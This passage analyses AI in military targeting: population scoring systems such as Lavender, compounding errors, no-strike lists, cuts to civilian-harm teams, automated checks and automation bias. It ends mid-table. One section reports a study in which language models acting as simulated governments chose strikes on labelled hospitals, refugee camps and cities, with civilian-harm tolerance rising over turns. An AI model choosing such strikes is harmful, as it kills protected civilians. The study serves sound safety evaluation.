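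It is not clear why the spreadsheet counted as incriminating. Software may have misread the title, or someone may have found the file on a suspect's device and treated everyone named in it as an associate. Either way, the students had done nothing except appear in the same document.

Scoring systems rate each person in a population by how much they resemble people the military already considers fighters. Developers give a program data about these suspected fighters, and it looks for features that are more common among them than among everyone else, such as calls to certain numbers, membership of a chat group or frequent changes of telephone. The program gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights for each person. The military chooses the score above which a person counts as a suspect. A person can get a high score without having done anything hostile.

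The danger is greatest when several clues have one innocent cause. Suppose that 1 adult in 100 in a town is a fighter, so the odds that a given adult is one are 1 to 99. Calls to known fighters are 12 times as common among fighters as among civilians. So are online connections to fighters, and so are trips past their base. If the clues are independent, an analyst can multiply the starting odds by 12 for each one:

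(1/99) × 12 × 12 × 12 ≈ 17.5

Odds of 17.5 to 1 mean a probability of about 95 percent that a man with all three clues is a fighter. But suppose his brother is a fighter who lives beside the base, and the man calls him, is connected to him online and drives past the base to visit him. The three clues then amount to little more than one fact, and multiplying by 12 only once gives a probability of about 11 percent. A program that counts the same family tie three times still gives 95 percent. Some methods can learn that clues overlap, but only if their training data contains enough civilians with fighters in the family.

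Doctors and teachers may have many ties to armed groups through their work. A surgeon in a war zone may phone wounded fighters and their commanders, and a head teacher may have the phone numbers of fighters whose children attend the school. Hamas ran Gaza's civil government, so a clinic manager there could have had routine contact with Hamas officials about salaries or electricity.

### Lavender's error rate

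The best-known figures on a military scoring system concern Israel's Lavender and come from the magazine +972, whose reporting relied on Israeli intelligence officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's 2024 analysis for the London defence institute RUSI, repeats the magazine's claim that Lavender misidentified people about 10 percent of the time and that the military considered this tolerable. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* reports that Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, but this figure does not show how many of them Israel attacked.

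The 10 percent presumably means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, so a list of 37,000 would wrongly include about 3,700 people. It could hardly mean that Lavender marked one civilian in ten, if the program scored most of the population, because Gaza had more than a million adults and a tenth of them would be far more than 37,000. The 3,700 would be fewer than 4 in every 1,000 adults but a tenth of the list, so the base-rate problem with image detectors also applies to scoring people.

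Even that estimate depends on who counted as a militant. If the people who checked a sample counted any employee of the Hamas government as a militant, the real number of errors would be higher. The estimate also depends on the cutoff score the military used. Lowering the cutoff adds people who resemble known fighters less than those already on the list, so the error rate usually rises. A rate measured at a high cutoff would therefore be too low for a lower one.

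The Israeli military disputes this account of its software. According to RUSI, it says its systems are tools for managing intelligence, which show correlations in data and do not create targets. Sylvia warns that outsiders cannot settle the facts without access to the systems, but argues that analysts would need to know how reliable the correlations are even if the military's description is right. This seems correct, because a correlation between a person and an armed group can mislead an officer whether the software labels it a target or a lead.

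Sylvia also found no sign that the military corrected its models while using them, and cites the magazine's claim that the military stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If the claim is true, few of the errors would have been discovered. The program could keep classifying a dead civilian as a confirmed fighter, and if developers later added that case to the training data, the next version would be worse.

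### From a person to a building

To strike someone marked by a scoring system, a military also has to know where they are. The Israeli military reportedly used another program, Where's Daddy?, to track marked people before a strike. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that Azure could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, which the military could compare with its own systems to pinpoint a location. A home can then end up on a list of proposed targets because of who sleeps there, although nothing about the house itself is military.

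If the score wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, everyone the attack harms is a victim of misidentification, including relatives whose deaths would be collateral damage if he were a fighter. A later check on collateral damage may not reveal the error. +972 reported that the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. These limits assume that the strike will hit a militant. If the man is a teacher, the staff are weighing his neighbours' deaths against a military gain that does not exist.

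False matches also accumulate at places that many people visit. Suppose a scoring system wrongly marks 1 adult in 200 as a fighter. A clinic that sees 1,000 adults a week will receive about five marked visitors even if no fighter ever goes there, while a house with four adults will usually have none. Software that ranks buildings by their number of marked visitors would put the clinic far above the house, and would do the same with a school at collection time. Dividing by the total number of visitors would remove much of this effect, but it would not help a hospital that really does treat many fighters. Such a hospital remains protected while it treats them, as the one at Kunduz did.

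People made this kind of inference before AI, as when American analysts reportedly suspected the Kunduz hospital because of one man. Scoring systems make the inference easy enough to apply to every building in a city.

The Gospel reportedly recommends buildings directly, so it matters even more for schools and clinics than Lavender does. No error rate comparable to Lavender's is public for the Gospel, so it is impossible to say how often it has proposed a civilian building, or how many such proposals came from visitors, old records or images.

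### A fictional kill chain

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that Airwars made with the AI Now Institute and published in July 2026, traces how suspicion moves between a place and a person. Its six stages are sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment afterwards. The two groups say that the story is fictional and simplified and does not copy any country's formal procedure, but that advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI it describes, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

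In the story, an army watches a town across the border. Over a month, its software flags twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army starts tracking every phone that enters the centre. One phone sends a text message, and the automatic translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst can see the original but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase sets off an emergency protocol.

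Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates him 7 out of 10, the minimum score for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the reasons for the score. About 30 percent of Christo's Facebook connections belong to that army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. The analyst skips the remaining reasons and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading crates onto trucks at the centre, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike.

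Much of this evidence is circular. The army examined Christo because he entered a suspicious building, and the building then looked more dangerous because a suspected fighter had entered it. His calls, online connections and trips could all reflect one friendship or family tie, like those of the man with the brother by the base. The drone operator saw "crates" after everyone had agreed that an attack was coming. The record seems to contain half a dozen separate signs of a threat, but without the translated phrase there would have been no emergency, so an analyst could have spent an hour on the file.

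The story is limited as evidence about real wars because its creators chose where each error would occur and made sure that nobody corrected it. Their claim that language models cannot account for nuances of dialect is also too strong. Current models often translate dialects well, but an army needs to know how often they fail on the slang, code words and poor recordings in its own intercepts. The story is more useful for showing where to add checks. A second translator, or a rule against counting a visit to the building as evidence about the building, would have broken this chain of errors.

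### How errors add up

Khlaaf describes such systems as several algorithms in a chain, each with flaws that feed into the next. Simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a case passes through four stages: translating a message, matching a phone to its owner, scoring the owner and identifying objects in drone video. Each stage is right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that every stage is right is

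0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each stage is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that every stage is right falls to 90 percent after two stages, 86 percent after three and 81 percent after four. For *n* stages that are each right with probability *p*, the chance is *pⁿ*. At 60 percent per stage, the top of Khlaaf's range for the baseline accuracy of military AI, only 13 percent of cases would get through four stages without an error.

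Errors at different stages often occur together. Poor audio, for example, might garble both the message and the caller's name, so that the translation and the match both fail. If the four stages always failed on the same cases, all of them would be right 95 percent of the time. If they never failed on the same case, the figure would be 80 percent. Independent errors would give about 81 percent, which is close to the worst case. But errors that occur together can be more dangerous to the person concerned, because several outputs then support the same false conclusion with no visible inconsistency.

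If reviewers caught and fixed half the errors at every stage, each stage would be right 97.5 percent of the time and the whole chain about 90 percent. But later stages can be less accurate than their tests suggest. A scoring system that is 95 percent accurate with the right person's data will not be that accurate if someone has given it the wrong phone number.

The 81 percent is not the share of strikes that hit a real military target, because some errors are harmless and others cause a force to miss a fighter. That share also depends on how rare real targets are, as it does with image detectors.

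Adding stages can make a process safer if each one examines the case afresh. Suppose four independent checks each wrongly flag 5 percent of civilians, and a person becomes a target only if all four agree. About 6 civilians in a million would then become targets. A stage adds this protection only if it tests the earlier conclusion instead of taking it as given. In the fictional chain, nobody translates the message again before scoring Christo, so the scoring cannot catch the translation error.

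### Tests of language models on targeting

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave on tasks that include choosing targets. Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) argues that refusing an obviously illegal order is a useful but incomplete sign, because trouble may develop over a series of decisions. He therefore ran 90 simulated crises and let the models choose targets.

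Each simulation had six fictional countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The menu included 15 strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, and five were on dual-use sites, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a port or a power station. The other five were on a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a civilian hospital and a residential city. Before each new turn, another prompt summarised what had happened so far. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in each of three regions.

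| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about 17% | 14.77 |

The countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even for LLaMA-3.1, civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 percent of them. That is still a poor result, because the menu labelled the sites as civilian and offered plenty of alternatives. The only statistically clear difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. That number did not clearly differ by region, but Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

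Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty value, averaged from three real attacks on similar sites. A railway station counted as 30 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This suggests that the models' tolerance for civilian harm grew as a crisis went on, which a test with a single question would miss. The values help compare models and turns, but Drinkall cautions against reading them as forecasts of real deaths.

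The models in the experiment are several generations old, and they acted as governments, while a model in a headquarters would usually advise an officer. Military versions may also have different training and instructions. LLaMA-3.1's high scores still show that the choice of model can matter, so a force would need to test the exact version it plans to use and retest it after each update.

Every model in the experiment was told which building was the hospital. The experiment therefore tested whether models would attack a known civilian site, whereas the chatbot in the ship case misidentified the cargo. To test for that error, a researcher could give a model delivery lists, translated calls and visitors' scores for a set of real hospitals and headquarters, without identifying any of them. The researcher would count how often the model described a hospital as military and how often it reported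 that the evidence was insufficient, and would check whether a second document based on the same mistake made it more confident.

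## Checks meant to keep hospitals off target lists

A false label in a target record leads to a strike only if every later check misses the error. Most of these checks compare the proposed target with other information about the site, such as a list of hospitals or a new photograph. They work only if someone has collected that information and a person or program looks at it before the strike.

### Who puts a hospital on the no-strike list

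The fullest public account of American no-strike lists is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the military has since replaced. Under it, each regional command keeps a list for its part of the world, which one coordinator should manage and the commander approves. Staff start by searching MIDB, the database that held the outdated Minab entry, for certain function codes. The code for a hospital is 43410 and for a medical clinic 43420, while codes for civilian schools begin with 496. The results form the core of the list, which therefore misses any clinic that an analyst coded as a barracks.

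Other people can propose sites missing from the database. Intelligence agencies and military units nominate them directly, and the instruction calls for allies and civilian departments to report their own locations. Anyone without access to the database has to go through the coordinator, and the instruction provides for some of this information to arrive by fax, phone, email or personal visit. A good report gives the site's name, coordinates, outline, staff numbers and working hours. The analysts responsible for that type of site then check the entry. If a site is in danger, the command can list it before anyone has verified it, which makes sense because wrongly sparing a building for a few days usually does much less harm than wrongly bombing it.

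Suppose a hospital complex is 400 metres long and the list of protected sites gives only its centre point. A program that searches within 100 metres of each aim point would not flag a bomb aimed at a ward 180 metres from the centre. If the list gives the corners of the complex, the program can test whether the aim point lies inside. The instruction therefore requires the same accuracy for protected sites as for targets, and warns that coordinates taken from coarser satellite images are not good enough for automated tools.

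It also has a rule for hospitals and schools inside military bases. Staff must give such a building its own record and outline, and must assume that it serves its protected purpose unless they confirm otherwise. The base can then be on the target list while the school is on the no-strike list. The rule dates from December 2015, about when the wall went up between the school at Minab and the naval base. It fits that case almost exactly, but it helps only after someone has noticed that a building is a school.

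Staff must compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever any of these lists changes, and check each target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. These checks can reveal that a planner has proposed a listed hospital by mistake, or that a crew is aiming at one. They fail if nobody does them in time, as happened at Kunduz.

### How a listed site can still come under attack

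A commander can take a site off the list after concluding that it has lost its protection. Staff then add a second record with a "hostile" function code beside the original, move the site to a target list, and note the date and reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may approve this. Forces can skip the paperwork if intelligence confirms military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the building. A footnote repeats the legal duty to warn a hospital before attacking it.

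The instruction's procedure for handling the site's records afterwards creates a risk. If the site shows no sign of returning to its old function within 12 months, commands should work with analysts to delete the protected record and leave only the military one. Analysts should keep the deleted entry under review, but the instruction merely recommends periodic reviews of the intelligence on the remaining target. If fighters left a hospital in the thirteenth month and doctors reopened it in the fourteenth, the database would describe a working hospital as a military site, and a search for hospitals would miss it.

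Many clinics never get onto the list. The law still protects them, but a planner who searches the list will not find them. Under the instruction, analysts who have no target list to guide them work through towns by size, starting with the national and regional capitals, then cities of more than 250,000 people, then those above 100,000, then those above 20,000, and finally everywhere else. This order covers the most people soonest, but it leaves village clinics until the end. A surgical team that moved into a cellar last week will be missing from the list whatever the size of the town. Planners should therefore treat a match as a strong reason to stop, and the lack of a match as very weak evidence that a building is not a clinic.

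### Messages and emblems

Aid groups can fill some of these gaps by sending their coordinates to the armed forces, a practice known as humanitarian notification. It is one part of deconfliction, the wider effort to keep military operations away from humanitarian work. *Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, proposes a prototype notification system and argues that deconfliction has historically relied too narrowly on the no-strike list.

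Notification can reveal a clinic that opened yesterday, or one in tents that no analyst would recognise in a satellite image. The senders also know what happens inside the building, which an image cannot show. But the message has to get from the office that receives it to the staff who choose targets, and then to the crew. American officials had the coordinates of MSF's hospital in Kunduz before the strike, but this did not prevent it. An organisation may also hesitate to tell an army where its patients are if it fears the army attacks hospitals on purpose.

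A receipt shows only that a message arrived. The force would help more by sending back the outline it has recorded and the entry's renewal date. The aid group could then spot a mistyped digit or report that the clinic has moved. Even this would not prove that a pilot can see the entry, so somebody would also need to ask units in the field to look up a few notified sites.

CNA treats visible identification as a backup for when deconfliction fails. A red cross on the roof can warn a crew about to fire at the wrong building, even if every record is mistaken. It does little to stop a cruise missile programmed hours earlier, unless an analyst saw the emblem in a recent image.

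The proposed digital emblem addresses a different danger, the hacking of medical and humanitarian computer systems. It would mark these systems so that hackers working for a warring party can recognise and spare them, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). Governments and Red Cross societies adopted a resolution by consensus that encouraged further work, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, *Digital Emblems (diem)*, covers the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, as well as the blue shield, which marks cultural property.

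The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) reports that the project entered its second phase at a launch in Geneva on 9 July 2026, with Switzerland and Microsoft among its partners. The ICRC is still consulting governments on how the emblem would fit into the law of war.

A server marked with a digital emblem might hold patient files for a hospital in another city, so a bomber crew could not use the mark to identify which building to avoid. Targeting software could use the emblem if it also carried the building's verified location. The emblem would then be closer to an automated notification system, and it would raise the same worry about giving coordinates to an enemy.

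### Vetting and recent photographs

Every method described so far works only if someone has already identified the hospital. Target vetting can catch a mistake that nobody has noticed, because reviewers check where the target's label came from and whether newer evidence supports it.

American doctrine leaves vetting optional, to save the intelligence agencies' time. An earlier manual treated it as more of a requirement, and according to Popular Science, a target needed vetting under that manual before agencies such as the CIA could approve it. Before vetting began, the target's electronic folder had to contain some information on possible collateral damage and on what intelligence a strike would gain or lose.

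A command could require vetting for some targets without asking the agencies to review every tank and radar. Sensible triggers would include a label that nobody has confirmed for two years, a warning that the record is out of date, and a school within a few hundred metres. Software can apply such rules to thousands of records in minutes. Vetters would still need evidence from outside the file, because analysts who reread the same old report may all repeat its error.

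A recent image is the obvious outside evidence for checking a target's label. The 2015 instruction says that images used to estimate collateral damage should be no more than 90 days old at the time of a strike. A commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no change in the civilian sites nearby. According to a footnote, the rule sets no standard for updating the database. An analyst could therefore comply with the rule by examining last month's image for houses around the target, without checking whether the target's own label was still correct.

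The December 2025 image of the schoolyard at Minab would have met the 90-day limit, but targeting officials were reportedly using much older images. Perhaps the rule had changed, or staff ignored it, or they used new images for the surroundings and old ones for the target. The published accounts don't resolve this.

A new photograph also helps only if the reviewer asks an open question about it. A reviewer checking that "the naval building" is still standing will see a building at the right coordinates in the Minab image and move on. One who has to describe the building before seeing its label is more likely to notice the play area. Such blind reviews take longer, so a force might reserve them for fixed targets in towns, where a day's delay usually matters least.

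### The people whose job was to look for civilians

Civilian-harm teams start by asking who lives, studies or receives treatment in the neighbourhood. According to the Los Angeles Times, their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings, estimating who will be present and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. ProPublica describes an American plan to place these specialists inside targeting teams so that they could object before a target reached the commander.

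The programme grew out of an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, in which the American military killed ten civilians it had mistaken for a threat. News investigations exposed other mistaken strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, and in August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. According to Just Security, the plan required teams at the combatant commands, including people to analyse the civilian environment, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them.

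The action plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which made the plan's aims standing policy and assigned continuing duties. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have such a policy, and a separate law requires it to run the centre.

The plan called for red teams to help avoid misidentifying targets. These are independent groups that look for weaknesses in planners' work. A red team might argue that a supposed headquarters is a clinic and ask the planners to prove otherwise. The Army held its first new red-team course in the autumn of 2023.

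The programme had serious problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Only three of ten combatant commands could show that they had even partly addressed the civilian environment in their war plans. This gap is significant because those plans contain the fixed targets that forces strike on the first day.

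Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the programme. Senior officers advised keeping it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or abolish the centre. The Army also proposed scrapping the action plan and the instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law behind the centre.

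As of April 2026 Hegseth had announced no formal decision, but much of the work had already stopped. The DoD Inspector General reports that the Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for a shared database of civilian harm, which was due to open on 1 October 2025. The centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026), and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant could help the remaining staff read more reports, but it would not include them in the meetings where commanders approve targets.

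The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times attributed the missing review at Minab partly to the staff cuts at Central Command and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory. Rehiring staff would therefore fix only part of the problem unless commanders also had to consult them.

In May 2026 the Inspector General warned that the department might no longer be complying with its own policy, and asked for a plan to meet its legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and disagreed that a plan was necessary. By August, Defense One reported that anger over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, which The Straits Times reported was in keeping with a commitment Admiral Cooper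 had made to Congress.

The programme never operated in full, so nobody knows how many mistaken strikes it would have prevented. Officials at the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the Inspector General that losing it raised the risk to civilians and to their own missions, since strikes on misidentified targets waste munitions as well as killing people. Their view deserves weight because they would also have had to deal with any delays the programme caused.

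### Software that searches for civilians

The programs described in earlier sections mostly help to find or rank targets. Similar technology can search for reasons not to strike, and it can check a thousand sites without the fatigue a human analyst would feel.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool called the Collateral Concern Check. It draws a circle around a proposed target and searches chosen data for schools, hospitals or housing inside the circle. The tool always searches the no-strike list, but because that list can be out of date, users may add other sources, such as mobile phone locations or recent photos from aid groups. They also choose the radius and how many times to run the check. Used carefully, these options could make the check a strong safeguard, but a hurried command could set a small radius, search only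 the no-strike list and still record that it had run the check.

A related program, Target Workbench, can use AI to search unstructured data, meaning information not organized into database fields. If an aid worker's report mentions a maternity clinic "in the old police post behind the market", a language model can extract the description and propose a location on the map. A person then confirms or rejects the location, and later checks can include the result. This could find clinics that are on no official list. It can also fail, for instance if two villages share a name or the clinic has deliberately avoided publicity. In a town without power or phone service, a search of phone data may suggest that a building is empty when its wards are full.

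David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these tools are very useful but would not apply to much of a war with China. He expected such a war to involve thousands of targets a day, with commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. He may be right about the bunkers, but a wrong record can list a school as a bunker, and a long target list leaves less time to find the mistake. A defence official quoted in the same article thought speed would greatly increase the danger to civilians. The official's argument seems better, and it makes automated searches more valuable in a large war.

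Image comparison software lines up two pictures of the same place, adjusts for the camera angle and light, and marks what has changed. New walls and entrances are easy to mark, although shadows and parked cars can produce false alarms. In the practice Albergotti describes, checking depends on a reviewer noticing something odd. A force could instead run the software first and direct reviewers to the changes it marks.

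The older image in a comparison should generally date from when someone last confirmed what the building was for. Comparing last year's image with this year's can show no change at a site whose label has been wrong for a decade. At Minab, comparing images from 2019 and 2026 might have shown little, because the building was already a school in both. The program would have needed the 2013 image, from when the building was still part of the base.

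Public maps offer a cheaper check. Some targeting experts hope software could compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and refer any target shown there as a civilian site to a person, The Decoder reports. This would probably work best for established schools and hospitals, which have names, reviews and telephone numbers. It would work badly for new clinics and in places where few people use such services. An armed group could also add a false hospital to a public map to protect a weapons store. A match should therefore delay the strike and prompt an investigation, but not automatically remove the target.

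After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added public information to the targeting process and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets.

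Maven's new function looks for evidence that would disqualify a target, which is a better task for a program than confirming one. But Maven cannot remove a target by itself or correct the official database. After it flags a school, a person still has to stop the strike, and someone else may have to correct the record. If no one corrects the record, the false label can carry over into the next war plan.

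### What a convincing test would measure

The only published result for the new Maven function is that it has caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but no one has published how many wrong records it missed or how many correct ones it flagged. To find out, testers need a set of sites whose real use they know from people on the ground. The set should include hospitals in former barracks, schools beside bases and clinics that appear on no list, mixed with real military sites that look similar. Testers would give the software only the data available on a chosen past date and hide the answers from its developers and users.

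Minab is an obvious case to include, but it would prove little by itself. The clues that mattered there are now well known, so a developer can easily build a tool that finds them.

The number of hospitals in the test also matters. A program that misses one hospital in ten has about a 4 percent chance of catching every hospital in a test of 30, since 0.9 to the power of 30 is about 0.04. A perfect score on 30 hospitals is therefore fairly good evidence that the program misses fewer than one in ten. Similar evidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred would take a perfect score on about 300.

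Testers should measure the whole process, including the people, because a reassuring result from the software can make reviewers less careful. In the hypothetical list below, 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites. Staff act correctly on every civilian site that the software flags, and reviewers then examine the rest.

| Civilian sites the software catches | Share of the remaining ones that reviewers catch | Civilian sites left on the list |
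|---|---|---|
| None (no software) | 60% | 4 |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 8 of 10 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 10% | 4.5 |

Good software makes the target list safer here even if reviewers almost stop looking. But if they relax that much, software that catches only half of the civilian sites makes the list slightly more dangerous than having no software. With these figures, the software has to catch more than about 56 percent of the civilian sites to make up for the weaker review.

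False alarms take time to check. If the better program also flags 10 percent of the 990 real military sites, analysts must examine 99 of those along with the eight civilian ones. At two hours each, this takes 214 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 27 analysts. Staff can manage that when they have months to prepare a campaign, but it is a heavy burden if the order to attack comes with two days' notice.

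The right balance between false alarms and missed hospitals depends on the target. Delaying an attack on a naval building usually does little harm, while delaying one on a missile launcher may allow it to fire. If a check misses a hospital, the attack kills patients and staff, and everyone in the district who needs surgery then has to go elsewhere or do without. Forces should therefore accept many more false alarms for fixed buildings than for launchers in open country.

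Different wording on the screen could reduce false reassurance. The software could display "no sign of civilian use found in these sources" instead of "clear", and list the sources with the date of the newest one. An officer who saw that the newest source was seven years old would have a reason to ask for another image.

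## Why human reviewers miss wrong targets

Software that flags a possible school can prevent a strike only if a person takes the flag seriously, and many wrong records never get a flag. People reviewed the building in Minab several times over the years, but it stayed on the target list. An officer's signature on a target therefore doesn't show that anyone could have caught a mistake in it.

### Approval and real review

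In March 2026 more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the Minab strike. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), they asked whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Learning that a human had verified it would explain very little, because a reviewer can "verify" a target by checking that its record is complete, even when the record is false. It would be more useful to know what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and what would have happened if one had objected.

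Formal approval means only that an authorised person agreed. For a review to change the outcome, the reviewer needs time, evidence from outside the record, an understanding of the software's limits, and the authority to refuse. An analyst who has only a false record will approve it even after two hours of careful reading. A new photograph could reveal the error, but an analyst with 20 seconds will barely look at it. If the software has no label for hospitals, it may label one "barracks, 82%", and a reviewer who doesn't know about the missing label can't tell what is wrong. Even a reviewer who spots the hospital may change nothing if a commander can dismiss objections to save time.

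The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by Arthur Holland Michel with comments from the organisation, describes how software can turn review into a formality. Without such software, one analyst might interpret a photograph, another compare it with intercepted calls and a third judge what the building was for, and any of them could object. A complex system can do all this work and present one recommendation, leaving the final reviewer to decide only whether to trust the system. That decision becomes harder as the system combines more steps.

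In its comments, the ICRC asks armed forces to make sure users can challenge an output, compare it with another source and disregard it. It also thinks a person who relies on a single system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target probably breaches the duty to assess all available information.

Campaigners and many diplomats call the goal "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the worry is that no person decides on each individual attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) extends the concern to AI that helps people choose targets, decide how much force to use and judge the likely harm to civilians. Governments have never agreed on a definition of the phrase. A person using decision-support software is always formally in control, so the dispute is about what makes that control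 meaningful.

A practical test of human review is whether reviewers have enough time, outside evidence, understanding and authority. An inspector could measure most of these. Computer logs can show how long reviewers kept a record open, which other sources they consulted and how often they refused a target. A very strict definition would set too high a standard, since commanders have always relied on reports they cannot check themselves.

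The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions growing concern about the erosion of meaningful human control. The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and Steven Feldstein, who had already said that operators in the Iran war had very little time to review each target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

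A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this might have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have paid little attention to such software because they wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement, when its recommendations come quickly and are hard to verify independently.

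### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who accepts the label "barracks" on a hospital makes an error of commission, acting on wrong advice. Failing to act because the machine gave no warning is an error of omission. If Bloomberg's sources are right that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, those staff were making this second kind of error.

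More accurate software can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who has checked 500 correct labels no longer expects to find a wrong one. The more accurate software may still be safer overall, but people are less likely to find the errors it does make.

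Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

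Trusting AI too much or too little can get people in a hospital killed. An officer who trusts it too much accepts a false label marking the hospital as a military site, while one who trusts it too little might ignore a warning that the building is a hospital, especially after checking 20 such warnings that turned out to be false. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI in general could therefore reduce the first error but increase the second. Staff need to know which outputs are reliable and under what conditions.

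### The experiment at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to join an online experiment, and 236 completed it. All were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

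The public sample came from an earlier experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. They gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, surveying only city dwellers in the last two. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to do so. Across the whole sample, people also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested.

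In both experiments, participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. The first five timed rounds were easier. In some of the later rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

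After giving a first answer, the participant usually received a recommendation and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. This made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participant got no advice and could not change the answer.

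The main results concern AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to follow wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
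| Rounds that the researchers counted as algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

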